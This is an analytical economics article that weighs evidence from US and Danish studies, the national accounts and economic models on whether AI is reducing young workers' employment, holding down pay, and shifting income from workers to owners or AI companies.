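AI's effect on employment also seems to depend on how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether people mostly hand tasks over to its assistant, Claude, or mostly get help with them. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in how much an occupation's use of Claude leaned toward handing tasks over. The difference was under 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 50. Getting help was not linked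 to lower employment, and workers over 40 gained slightly in occupations where it was common. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge from practice.

They also tested other explanations. The table shows the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations at firms that ADP has covered since 2018. The ranges are 95% margins of error.

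| What the comparison adjusts for | Ages 22–25 | Ages 41–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 (±7) | +3.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (±8) | +2.5 |
| Working from home | −15.2 (±9) | +2.1 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 (±10) | 0.0 |
| All three | −8.0 (±11) | +0.8 |

Education is the most serious complication. Graduates are concentrated in exposed occupations, and they make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for this halves the gap and makes it hard to distinguish from zero. If something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the lower figure is closer to AI's effect. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The gap also appears among occupations with few graduates, so education can't fully explain it.

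Some of the decline came before generative AI. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. By November 2022, the first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic rise. The other 17 came over the more than three years since, and a return to normal can't explain them.

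The ADP figures may also exaggerate the national picture, because the sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large official household survey. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was similar in both sources (23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey). In education, health and public administration, exposed jobs did somewhat worse than others in the ADP data but much better in the survey. The evidence for a shortfall is therefore much stronger in the first group of industries than in the second.

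Brynjolfsson and his co-authors present these findings as descriptive. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they "cannot yet answer that question definitively" when discussing whether AI is the cause. Comparisons within the same firm give similar results, but those results have become more sensitive to the choice of method. ADP removes firms' names from the data, so the economists can't check whether the firms hiring fewer young people are the ones using AI. The closest they get is a comparison of states, in which the fall was steepest where people use Claude most.

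### Danish firms that adopted AI early

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler), a September 2026 working paper from Denmark's central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, combines an official survey of firms' technology with a register of every wage payment in the country. It compares firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms that reported not using it.

The economists projected each firm's 2021 and 2022 employment path forward and measured how far the firm later departed from it. They did this because adopters tend to be larger and to employ more people in exposed occupations, so comparing their size with that of other firms would reveal little about the effect of adoption. Suppose an adopter was on course for 60 staff by late 2025 but has 51, which is 15% below its path, while a similar firm without AI was on course for 50 but has 48, which is 4% below. The economists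 would attribute the difference of 11 percentage points to being an adopter.

Before 2023 the two kinds of firm followed their paths almost equally closely. A gap then opened and widened steadily, to about 6% after two years and 11% by late 2025. The gap came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, which ended up about 15% below their path. Larger adopters stayed on theirs but moved jobs from exposed occupations to others. Across all adopters, employment in exposed occupations was about 25% below trend, compared with 7% elsewhere.

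As in the United States, firms adjusted by hiring less, which mostly affected young and highly educated workers. Wages did not change in response. Among small firms, the fastest-growing adopters grew about as much as the fastest-growing firms without AI, but adopters with middling or weak growth lagged behind comparable firms. AI may therefore make it easier for a firm that isn't expanding to leave vacancies unfilled.

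Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the shortfall, because firms choose whether to adopt it. A manager who wants to run the business with fewer people may buy AI as part of that plan, but would have hired less even without it. About half of adopters said AI had not yet been profitable, which is a little surprising if it was already replacing many staff.

Another difficulty is that a firm can fall below its extended path while still growing. If its workforce grew by 6% a year in 2021–2022 and by 3% a year afterwards, it would be about 8% below the path after three years without having cut any jobs. Many firms were likely to slow down after 2022 because those two years included the recovery from the pandemic. This would bias the result only if adopters slowed more than other firms for reasons unrelated to AI, which is possible because the two groups differed from the start.

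The size of the estimated effect also depends on the method. In June, *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) put the shortfall at about 8% after two years, or about 14% with more weight on the non-adopters that most resembled adopters. The September figure for two years is 6%. All three estimates show a shortfall, but they vary too much to base a forecast on any one of them.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), an earlier Danish study, found that people who used AI chatbots had the same earnings and hours as comparable people who didn't. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%, and the finding held even for people who used chatbots daily or reported large time savings. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, teachers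 and office clerks. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

Humlum and Vestergaard found the decline in young workers' employment in exposed occupations, but it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that encouraged use had taken on new tasks because of the tools, such as checking AI's output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Most users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job.

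Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues also studied the rest of Europe, in a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements that used data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. Because firms choose whether to adopt AI, they used adoption rates among similar American firms to predict adoption in Europe. They found that AI raised output per worker by 4% without harming employment, although their results describe only the short run.

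### How the findings can coexist

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, regularly checks whether AI has changed the US job market. Its October 2026 analysis found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). It also found that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival.

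A 19% shortfall among young workers has only a small effect on total employment because there are few of them. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022, so young workers in those groups are under 6% of employees. Even if AI caused the whole 21-point gap, it would have lowered total employment by at most about 1.2% over three and a half years, and by less if some of these people found other work. Employment at the same firms grew by 6% over that time.

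The headline figures for autumn 2026 are also inconclusive. In late September, Berger (2026) reported in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, a newsletter on the US job market, that new claims for unemployment benefit had been below 200,000 for two weeks in a row, a sign that layoffs were very low. Job adverts on the recruitment site Indeed were also higher than a year earlier, after almost four years of declines. Berger judged that the job market was improving, but only slowly.

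The small number of layoffs is consistent with firms cutting back by not hiring, but also with AI having no effect on jobs. A general slowdown in hiring hurts young people most, with or without AI, because they are the ones looking for a first job.

The two Danish studies are harder to reconcile. Both use official employment records, but the central bank's economists already found a gap of about 6% by the end of 2024, when Humlum and Vestergaard's data stop. The central bank's later data therefore explain why the gap is now larger, but not the whole difference between the studies.

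One likely reason is that the studies define adopters differently. The central bank's study isolates firms that were using AI in 2023. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers in late 2024 whether their employer encouraged chatbots, so some of those workplaces had probably started only recently. About 40% of workers at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots had also used them at work. Recent adoption in the first group and unprompted use in the second would both shrink any difference between them.

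The choice of baseline could matter too. The firm whose growth slowed from 6% to 3% a year is well below its earlier growth path, so it counts toward a shortfall in the central bank's method. But since 2023 it has grown at the same rate as a firm that grew by 3% a year throughout, so a study that compares only the changes since then would find no effect.

Humlum and Vestergaard find that the decline in young workers' jobs is no steeper where employers promote AI. This weakens the case that AI caused the decline, and something else probably explains part of it. But the result doesn't rule AI out, because AI can also reduce hiring at firms that don't use it. A translation agency may lose orders because its customers now use AI, and another firm may hold back on recruiting because it expects AI to do the work soon. Comparing adopters with other firms would miss both effects, since they also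 reduce hiring in the comparison group.

### The evidence on pay

The ADP records show little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed occupations, but this was not specific to the young. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear relationship with exposure, and older recruits in exposed jobs did slightly better than others. Base pay excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in well-paid exposed occupations, so these records could miss some of the adjustment in pay.

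*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a widely reported July paper from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, reached the opposite conclusion. It compared pay across 321 US occupations from 2015 to 2025, counting an occupation as highly exposed if people had used Claude for at least half of its tasks. After 2023, real wages in the highly exposed occupations grew by 6.7% less than in the others, but the paper found no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok concluded that firms were taking the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

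This evidence is weak because only 11 occupations met the definition and the result depends heavily on the threshold. If the threshold is 40% of tasks instead of half, the effect shrinks to 1.9%. At 60%, it is 1.7% and indistinguishable from zero. Edlich and Slok describe their main figure as lying between the other two, but it is more than three times as large as either.

It is also unclear what the 6.7% measures. The paper reports an estimate for blue-collar work, although none of the 11 highly exposed occupations is blue-collar. That suggests the calculation used each occupation's exposure score instead of splitting occupations into two groups. If so, 6.7% would be the gap between an occupation with no exposure and one in which AI does every task. The 11 occupations score about 0.63 on average and the rest about 0.16, so the typical gap between the two groups would be roughly 3%.

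Changes in pay within occupations don't suggest a general decline either. Real pay fell by 6.1% for computer programmers, the most exposed group, but rose by 2.1% to 3.2% in the next four most exposed occupations: customer service representatives, data entry keyers, medical records specialists and market research analysts. Customer service representatives make up nearly half of the 5.8 million workers the paper describes as affected.

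The estimated effect on employment was a fall of about 6%, with a margin of error that ran from a fall of a fifth to a rise of a tenth. The lack of a detectable effect therefore doesn't rule out job losses, and the data can't support the claim that firms chose to lower pay rather than cut staff.

Another problem is that the wage data come from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey, and the agencies that run it warn against comparing its figures from year to year. Berger raised the survey's proper use as an issue in his discussion of AI exposure and wage growth. *OEWS Wages*, a guide from California's employment department (EDD), says the survey gives accurate estimates for a point in time, but using it to compare periods "is not encouraged". BLS also says that it did not design the published estimates for comparisons over time, although researchers with access to its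 confidential records can follow some of the same employers.

Each May's estimate from the BLS survey pools six rounds of data, one from that May and five from the previous two and a half years, and BLS uses a model to update the older wages. Five of the six rounds behind the May 2023 figures therefore date from November 2022 or earlier, yet the Apollo paper treats 2023 as the first year of AI's effect. Pooling can hide a recent fall in pay or spread it over several years, and some of the measured change comes from the model.

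Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, considers the sample too small to be convincing, according to 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese report of a CNBC story. He also points out that if AI makes software cheaper, firms may spend the savings on other workers. Pay in exposed jobs would then look worse by comparison, partly because pay elsewhere had risen. In the same report, Acemoglu says there is no convincing evidence yet that AI has had a significant effect on the pay of any industry or group, though he sees growing evidence of an effect on entry-level jobs.

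US real wages and salaries fell by 0.4% in the year to June 2026, 凤凰网 reports, citing the official Employment Cost Index. Prices were rising quickly, and pay growth was slowing from the unusual rates of the pandemic years. A fall in real pay across nearly all jobs is evidence about AI only if pay in jobs exposed to AI falls further behind.

### Why wages may move late

Flat pay is not strong evidence against a wage ceiling, because wages adjust slowly. Employers usually set pay once a year or by contract, and they avoid cutting it because cuts anger the people they want to keep. It is easier to freeze pay and let inflation reduce its real value. Suppose a claims handler earns $25 an hour and AI has lowered the ceiling on her wage to $20 in today's money. If her employer freezes her pay and prices rise by 3% a year, her real wage will take about seven and a half years to fall to the ceiling.

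Her employer can reduce staff much faster. If 15 of every 100 handlers leave each year and nobody replaces them, about 61 remain after three years. None of them has taken a pay cut, and the firm has laid nobody off. The people who lose out are those who would have applied for the other 39 jobs, most of them probably young. The American and Danish records show roughly this pattern.

Starting pay should react sooner, because employers can offer new hires less without breaking a promise. The flat starting pay in the ADP data is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that wages are just slow to adjust. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Hazell and Taska which suggests that employers are reluctant to lower pay for new hires too. Firms may also be choosing from a larger pool of applicants and getting better people for the same money, which would be a pay cut that payroll records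 don't show. Or AI may be raising pay in some exposed occupations and lowering it in others, as the expertise theory predicts, so the average hardly changes.

In Denmark, annual contracts are a weaker explanation for why pay has not responded to AI, and each further pay round without a response weakens it more. Most workers in the occupations Humlum and Vestergaard studied negotiate pay with their employer every year. By the end of 2024, they had been through about two rounds since ChatGPT appeared, and by late 2025, when the central bank's data end, they had been through a third.

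But both Danish studies compare users of AI with non-users, which is a poor way to detect a fall in pay across a whole occupation. If two insurers hire claims handlers from the same pool of people and only one buys AI, the lower demand for handlers reduces what both have to pay. Pay at the two insurers would then be the same, however far it had fallen. Bonin and colleagues make the same point about their own result, which they say is partly a property of the study design. A better test would compare pay for the same kind of work before and after AI could do it, including at firms that never bought AI.

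Changes in who has a job distort average pay in both directions. Firms in well-paid industries such as technology have been laying people off while restaurants, hotels and health care have been hiring, which lowers the national average. Within an occupation exposed to AI, hiring fewer beginners raises the average. The Employment Cost Index avoids most of this distortion by tracking a fixed mix of jobs, but it doesn't separate occupations by AI exposure.

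Pay records for exposed occupations may miss some losses. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead has lost income because of the weaker market for programmers, but her wage is recorded as shop pay. Acemoglu expects AI in the United States to eventually reduce pay more than the number of jobs, because workers there move between jobs easily and have a thin safety net, so they have to accept lower-paid work. Detecting that effect would require records that follow young people into whatever jobs they take.

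Denmark has employment and pay records for its whole population. So far, they show no clear divergence since 2023 between young and older workers in employment rates or hourly wages. Bonin and his co-authors think AI has spread slowly enough, compared with normal job turnover, for people whom AI-adopting firms didn't hire to find work elsewhere.

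## Has income already moved from workers to owners?

In the United States, a large share of income has moved from workers to owners, but most of the shift came before capable AI assistants were on the market. The evidence comes from the national accounts, because payroll records cover what firms pay their workers but not what the firms earn.

The most quoted figure is the labour share for US businesses outside farming, which was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, then the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). In December the Bureau put the third quarter at 52.7%. The share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), which reports a November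 speech by Barr.

The US Commerce Department's measure for the whole economy is lower still. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income (all income earned from production in the country) in the third quarter, while corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This year is likely to be the first full year since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half of US income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

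### Why there are several labour shares

| Measure | Level in 2026 | What counts as pay | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS labour share | 52.7% (third quarter) | Pay and benefits, plus an estimate for the self-employed | Output of businesses outside farming |
| Employee compensation | 49.6% (third quarter) | Pay and benefits of employees only | Gross domestic income |
| Wages and salaries | 41.2% | Cash pay only | GDP |

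The measures treat self-employed people differently. Nobody can observe how much of a self-employed plumber's income is pay for her work and how much is a return on her van and her business. BLS assumes that her work earns the same per hour as that of employees in the same sector, while the Commerce Department's measure counts none of her income as pay. If she closes the business and joins a firm for the same money, the Commerce Department's measure rises although nobody's income has changed.

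They also cover different parts of the economy. BLS's figure covers about 76% of GDP and leaves out government, non-profits and owner-occupied homes. Pay makes up most of government's measured output. Housing involves almost no pay, because the accounts treat homeowners as landlords who collect rent from themselves. Rising rents therefore lower labour's share of the whole economy even if no employer changes anything.

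All three measures include depreciation in the total. Suppose output is 100, workers receive 55, and 15 goes on replacing worn-out equipment. Workers get 55% of output but about 65% of the 85 left after replacement. If depreciation rises to 18 and workers receive 53, the published share drops by two points, but workers still get about 65% of what is left. Owners' income after replacement falls from 30 to 29.

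AI could cause a drop of this kind. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that net US imports of large computers, the trade category that covers AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in summer 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. If firms kept buying at that rate, replacing the extra machines would eventually cost about 1.3% of GDP a year, which alone would lower the published labour share by about 0.8 points.

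Most of that effect is still to come, because the machines are new. Depreciation can't explain the rise in profits either, since the accounts measure profits after subtracting it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that profit per unit of output at US non-financial corporations rose by 18.7% in the year to the third quarter, while labour costs per unit fell by 0.8%. These figures cover only corporations, so they don't depend on guesses about what self-employed people earn.

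### Did the money go to owners?

*The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (Long, 2026), a post for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argues that income not paid as wages doesn't necessarily go to shareholders. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68%. Rental income, much of it the notional rent of homeowners, grew by 92%, and taxes on production and imports, including tariffs, by 87%. Dividends and interest grew by only 52%. Corporate profits after tax grew by 113%, but companies kept most of the increase.

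Long is right that some of the money went to governments and homeowners, but the argument about profits is weaker. Profits that a company keeps still belong to its shareholders and tend to raise its share price. Some of the "undistributed" profit also reached shareholders in cash through share buybacks, which the accounts don't count as dividends. Long's growth rates and the latest shares of GDP (12.4% for profits and 41.2% for wages) imply about $24 of after-tax profit for every $100 of wages in 2015 and about $30 in 2026.

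Households also do not seem to have made up for slow wage growth with other income. *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low* (McGeever, 2026) reports that in February 2026 they were drawing on savings to keep spending, and that the savings rate had fallen to 3.5%, its lowest in more than three years.

### Most of the fall came before AI assistants

The table shows BLS's labour share over time. The figures marked "about" are calculated from BLS's indexes of labour costs and prices, scaled to match the published figure for the second quarter of 2026.

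| Period | Labour share |
|---|---|
| Late 1960 | 66.2% |
| Early 2000 | 63.9% |
| 2017 | about 56% |
| Early 2024 | about 54.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | about 54.6% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

The 1960 figure comes from Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), and the 2000 figure from Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026). Workers' share fell 11 points between 2000 and mid-2026. About 7.5 of those points were lost by 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and more than nine by early 2024, when AI assistants were still poor at long tasks.

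One explanation is that workers lost bargaining power. Gulf Daily News lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes of the long decline. Phillips notes that employers briefly scrambled for workers during the pandemic, but that workers' position has worsened markedly since.

Trade can lower labor's share of income without anyone taking a pay cut. When a clothing company closes its American sewing factories and imports the clothes, the sewing wages disappear from the US national accounts, but the profits from the brand remain.

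Market concentration can also lower the labour share. Suppose two retail chains earn equal incomes, and one pays 70% of its income to workers while the other pays 50%, so the industry's labour share is 60%. If the second chain grows until it earns three quarters of the industry's income, the industry's labour share falls to 55%, even though each chain still pays workers the same share of its own income. A firm with few competitors can also raise its prices without raising pay.

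Earlier automation is a fourth possible cause. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that from 1987 to 2017, automation displaced workers much faster than new tasks created work for them. The four causes overlap, since a factory owner who can move production abroad or buy a robot has more power in pay negotiations, so it is hard to say how many of the 11 points each one explains.

The labour share has risen slightly since about 1995 in Japan and the ten European countries that Autor and Kausik studied, although these countries had access to the same computers and robots as the United States. Technology alone therefore can't explain the American fall, and differences in bargaining, competition or industry must matter too. The American fall also looks much smaller in Autor and Kausik's data than in the BLS series. In their data, the share fell by about 0.1% a year between 1954 and 2019.

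### Why the share fell again in 2026

The share hardly moved between early 2024 and mid-2025, then fell by almost two percentage points in a year. AI assistants improved greatly over that year, so they may have contributed to the drop. Writing for S&P Global in June, Scheid (2026) attributed the low share at least partly to AI adoption. Roytburg reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, disagrees and attributes recent productivity gains to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and firms hiring less after the pandemic.

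BLS's own figures allow a more direct check, because the labour share has three parts:

labour share = hourly pay ÷ (output per hour × price of output)

If AI were lowering workers' share of income by letting firms produce more with fewer people, output per hour should be growing faster than before. The table uses figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in September, covering all US businesses.

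| Year to | Hourly pay | Output per hour | Price of output | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | +4.3% | +2.1% | +2.0% | about 54.6%, almost unchanged |
| Second quarter of 2026 | +3.5% | +2.1% | +4.7% | down to 52.8% |

Output per hour grew equally fast in both years. The labour share fell in the second year because firms' prices rose much faster and pay rose more slowly. Roytburg attributes the inflation of that spring and summer to oil, and the economics blogger econjared calls it war-induced in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* Oil producers employ few people for what they earn, so a jump in the oil price raises their profits far more than their wage bills.

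This doesn't rule out a role for AI. Pay might have kept up better with prices if workers hadn't feared being replaced, and a fall in bargaining power wouldn't show up in output per hour. But a simpler explanation is that prices jumped and pay had not yet caught up. Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, finds that the return on capital in US corporations outside finance has been unusually high since the pandemic, Phillips reports. That shift began too early for capable assistants to have caused it.

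Quarterly changes of a few tenths of a point in the share are also unreliable, because they are no larger than the revisions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first published 52.9% for the second quarter, then 52.8%. In November it called 53.0% for the third quarter the lowest in the series, so it must have revised the second-quarter figure back up by then. A month later it cut the third-quarter figure to 52.7%.

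### Studies that look at AI itself

Two studies try to measure AI's effect on the labour share directly. The European one, *AI and the Distribution of Income Between Capital and Labour* by Minniti, Prettner and colleagues, covers 238 regions in 21 countries from 2000 to 2017. It compares each region's labour share with its number of patents for technologies such as machine learning, language processing and image processing. A doubling of AI patent intensity was associated with a labour share 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower. The decline was sharpest in regions with a strong industrial base.

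People with medium and high levels of education lost the most, mainly through lower pay rather than fewer jobs. Low-skilled workers lost less because their employment grew slightly. This resembles the UK model in which AI mostly takes over the tasks of high earners. Minniti and colleagues found no matching gain in productivity, so by the pay identity, average pay would fall along with workers' share of income.

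Patents are a poor measure of AI use, though. They record where people invent a technology, so a region full of insurers that use software from elsewhere could score zero. They also miss software that companies keep secret or give away. The data stop five years before ChatGPT, at a time when AI mostly recognised images, made predictions and translated text.

Patents may lower the labour share for reasons unrelated to automation. Royalties from inventions add to a company's income but involve few wages, so the labour share could fall in regions with many corporate research centres even if no machine replaced a worker. The result is a warning sign, but it concerns an earlier kind of AI, and it would be a mistake to use it to predict the effect of assistants.

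*AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) uses records covering nearly all US employers from 2017 to 2024. Johnston and Makridis scored each industry in each state for exposure to AI, based on the occupations it employed before the pandemic and how much of their work AI could do. The same industry can score differently in different states. The oil industry in Texas, for instance, employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers from the oil industry in Oklahoma. The study compared how more and less exposed industries fared, after removing the effects of anything common to a whole state or a whole industry in a given year.

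Summarizing their research, Makridis and Johnston report that by 2024 an industry one standard deviation more exposed to AI had about 10% more output, 3.9% more employment and a 4.8% larger wage bill. They calculate that workers received about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output. For example, if output was 100 and pay was 60, output would rise to 110 and pay to 62.9, so workers would get 2.9 of the extra 10.

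On those figures the labour share falls by 2.8 points, from 60% to 57.2%. Makridis and Johnston write that it falls by five percentage points, but they seem to have subtracted the growth rate of pay from that of output, which gives a fall of 5%, not five points. The working paper's abstract gives a smaller output gain of 7%. If the wage bill still grew by 4.8%, workers would receive 41% of the gain and their share would fall by 1.2 points. The labour share falls in both versions, but the size of the fall is very uncertain.

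Employment rose by about 4% where AI needs a person to work with it. Where AI can do tasks by itself, employment didn't change significantly and total wages fell slightly.

Workers did gain in absolute terms. Hourly pay in 2023–2024 was about 1% higher for each standard deviation of exposure (1.4% for graduates and 0.46% for everyone else). In this study, average pay rises while workers' share of income falls, whereas in the European study both fall. Some of the pay gain came from people moving to better-paid occupations. Employment rose with exposure in states where workers often changed jobs before AI, but hardly changed in states where they seldom did. That fits the bargaining explanation, since people who can easily leave are better able to ask for a share of the gains.

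The timing is the main reason to doubt that AI caused these effects. They begin in 2021, which Makridis and Johnston attribute to early business tools such as GitHub Copilot and Jasper, a program for writing marketing text. Copilot was still in a limited preview that year, and it is hard to believe that such tools had already changed the output of whole industries. The economy was also recovering from the pandemic in 2021, and firms with many programmers and writers could work from home more easily. Comparing the same industry across states controls for a national software boom, but not for a boom in one state whose software firms happened to employ more programmers.

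Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* raises this problem for exposure studies generally. Exposed occupations also differ from others in how much firms over-hired during the pandemic, how easily people can do them remotely, and how much they depend on trade or immigrant workers.

### What would show that AI is moving the share?

The clearest sign that AI has moved income from workers to owners would be a fall in labor's share of income concentrated in industries that use AI heavily. The fall would begin when those industries adopted capable assistants and be larger than their earlier trend would predict. Output per hour there should also rise faster than pay, and the gap should persist once oil prices settle. If labor's share of national income instead recovers as wages catch up with prices, the drop in 2026 probably had little to do with AI.

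Economists would also need to count the AI suppliers together with their customers. Suppose a British insurer has an income of £100 million, pays its staff £60 million and keeps £40 million. It then replaces a third of its staff with an AI service that costs £15 million, which reduces its staff pay to £40 million. Because the service is a purchase from another company, the insurer's income falls to £85 million, and staff pay is 47% of that. If the AI company pays its own staff £3 million, workers at the two companies receive £43 million of the original £100 million, or 43%.

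If the AI company is American, the £15 million counts as an import and isn't part of British GDP. Britain's labour share would then fall by less than workers' share of the income from insuring people, and some of the owners' gain would appear in the US accounts. A stable labour share in Europe would therefore be weaker evidence that AI had no effect than a stable share in the US, where the largest AI companies are based.

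Firms' use of AI also has to be widespread before it noticeably changes the national labour share. If AI cut the labour share by five points in industries that together produce a tenth of business output, the national share would fall by only half a point, about as large as the revisions to a single quarter. An effect should therefore appear in data for individual industries years before it appears in the national figure. Brookings expects lasting effects to take years to appear in employment, output or productivity data, because the effects of earlier technologies appeared only after firms had reorganised their work.

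## Who keeps the gains: AI companies, the firms that use AI, or their customers?

When an insurer replaces some of its staff with an AI service, the saving can go to the insurer's shareholders, to the AI company or to policyholders through lower premiums. The AI's price doesn't determine who gets the saving. Even when AI is very cheap, owners' share of income can rise, or owners can gain nothing.

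### One dollar of saved cost

Suppose an insurer pays $1.10 in wages for each claim a person processes. AI can do the same work for 10 cents, which covers the chips, the electricity and the AI company's own staff. The saving is one dollar per claim, and who gets it depends on how much competition there is among AI companies and among insurers.

If several AI companies compete, they undercut one another until the price of AI is 10 cents a claim. If insurers compete too, they cut premiums by a dollar per claim to win customers. Policyholders then keep the whole dollar, and neither the AI companies nor the insurers earn more than before.

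If only one company sells AI that is good enough, it can charge almost as much as the handler costs, say $1.09. Insurers still buy because they save a cent, and the AI company keeps 99 cents.

If AI companies compete but one insurer has no competitors, the insurer pays 10 cents for AI and decides how much of the saving to pass on to customers. It will pass on some, because lower premiums bring in more customers. In the textbook case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a monopolist passes on half.

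| Market | Price of AI per claim | AI company keeps | Insurer keeps | Policyholders keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing AI companies, competing insurers | $0.10 | $0 | $0 | $1.00 |
| Dominant AI company, competing insurers | $1.09 | $0.99 | $0 | $0.01 |
| Competing AI companies, dominant insurer | $0.10 | $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

AI costs 10 cents whether or not one insurer dominates the market, but owners gain half the saving if one does and nothing if none does. The fall in token prices alone is therefore weak evidence of whether income is moving to capital.

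The handler loses the work in every case. But policyholders who save a dollar will spend it on something else, and if that spending is typical of the economy, about 60 cents will become someone's pay. A dollar of profit goes to owners first, and workers get a share only when the owners spend or invest it.

### Barr's two scenarios

In a speech at Yale in November 2026, Barr described two ways the AI market could develop, without predicting either. Continued competition could make AI "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity, with gains widely shared", much as happened with the internet (Reuters, 2026). Alternatively, a few companies could dominate the market, and their owners would take a growing part of the gains while labour's share of income kept falling.

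The winners' managers and owners could then become much richer while small businesses struggled to get comparable technology, according to IANS's *US* (2026), a news agency report of the speech. Barr said competition had kept access fairly broad so far, and that some businesses might meet most of their needs with smaller models.

Barr gave his reasons for expecting concentration in his July speech, which drew on work by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra. More data and computing power make better models, which favours the largest companies. AI also helps to develop its successors, so a leader's advantage could keep growing. The second argument has become less speculative. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic warns in its filing for a stock market listing that AI may soon speed up the company's progress dramatically. If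 several companies reach that point at about the same time, though, the gap between them need not widen.

Cheap AI alone would not bring about Barr's commodity scenario, because a dominant insurer can keep half the saving no matter how little it pays for AI. He acknowledged in July that competition alone would not reduce inequality, because labour and capital markets also affect how the gains are divided. Most of the gains that reach owners would go to the rich, who hold most of the wealth.

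### What an AI monopoly would do to pay

A monopoly in AI would be bad for the economy but could be good for the workers AI replaces, according to a model by Jackson and Kanik. The model compares competing AI producers with a single producer that knows its decisions affect wages.

The simplest version has only two groups, equal in size: substitutable workers, whom AI can replace, and builders, the only people who can make AI. The table, calculated from the paper's equations, shows what happens when an hour of a builder's time produces enough AI to do four hours of substitutable work. Total output before AI is set to 100.

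| | Before AI | Competing AI producers | AI monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutable workers' pay | 50 | 25 | 34.7 |
| Builders' pay | 50 | 100 | 72.1 |
| Monopoly profit | – | 0 | 11.8 |
| Total output | 100 | 125 | 118.6 |

The monopolist makes less than half as much AI as competing producers would and sells it for 39% more. The wage for work that AI can do still equals the price of AI, so it falls by 31%, compared with 50% under competition. Builders earn less than they would under competition because the monopolist hires fewer of them, partly to avoid driving up their pay. Adoption is slower, and output grows by 18.6% instead of 25%.

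In the competitive column, cheap AI shifts no income to capital. The model has no capital owners, so workers receive all the income, but half of them lose half their pay. Under monopoly, owners take 10% of income, and the worst-hit workers do better than they do under competition.

Substitutable workers should still prefer competition if the government is willing to redistribute, since there is more to share. Under competition, restoring their pay to 50 would leave builders with 75. Under monopoly, builders would have 56.8 if the monopolist kept its profit. (The profit, 11.8, is less than the 15.3 that substitutable workers have lost, which matters for taxes on AI profits.)

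Competition between AI producers doesn't guarantee that customers get the gains either. In the model, much of the gain goes to builders because they are scarce. Jackson and Kanik point out that the same applies to other scarce inputs, such as computing infrastructure, energy, land and data. If chips are in short supply, competing AI companies will bid up chip prices, and part of the saved dollar will go to chip makers.

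The model behind the monopoly result leaves out two important possibilities, that high profits could draw rivals into the market and that they could pay for better AI.

### When the AI comes from abroad

The calculation is different for a country that buys its AI from a foreign company, because the supplier's profit goes abroad. A British insurer that replaces £20 million of staff pay with a £15 million American AI service gains £5 million, but £15 million of income goes to the United States. Britain gains overall only if the displaced staff can produce more than £15 million elsewhere, three quarters of their former pay. If competition cut the AI bill to £3 million, that threshold would fall to £3 million.

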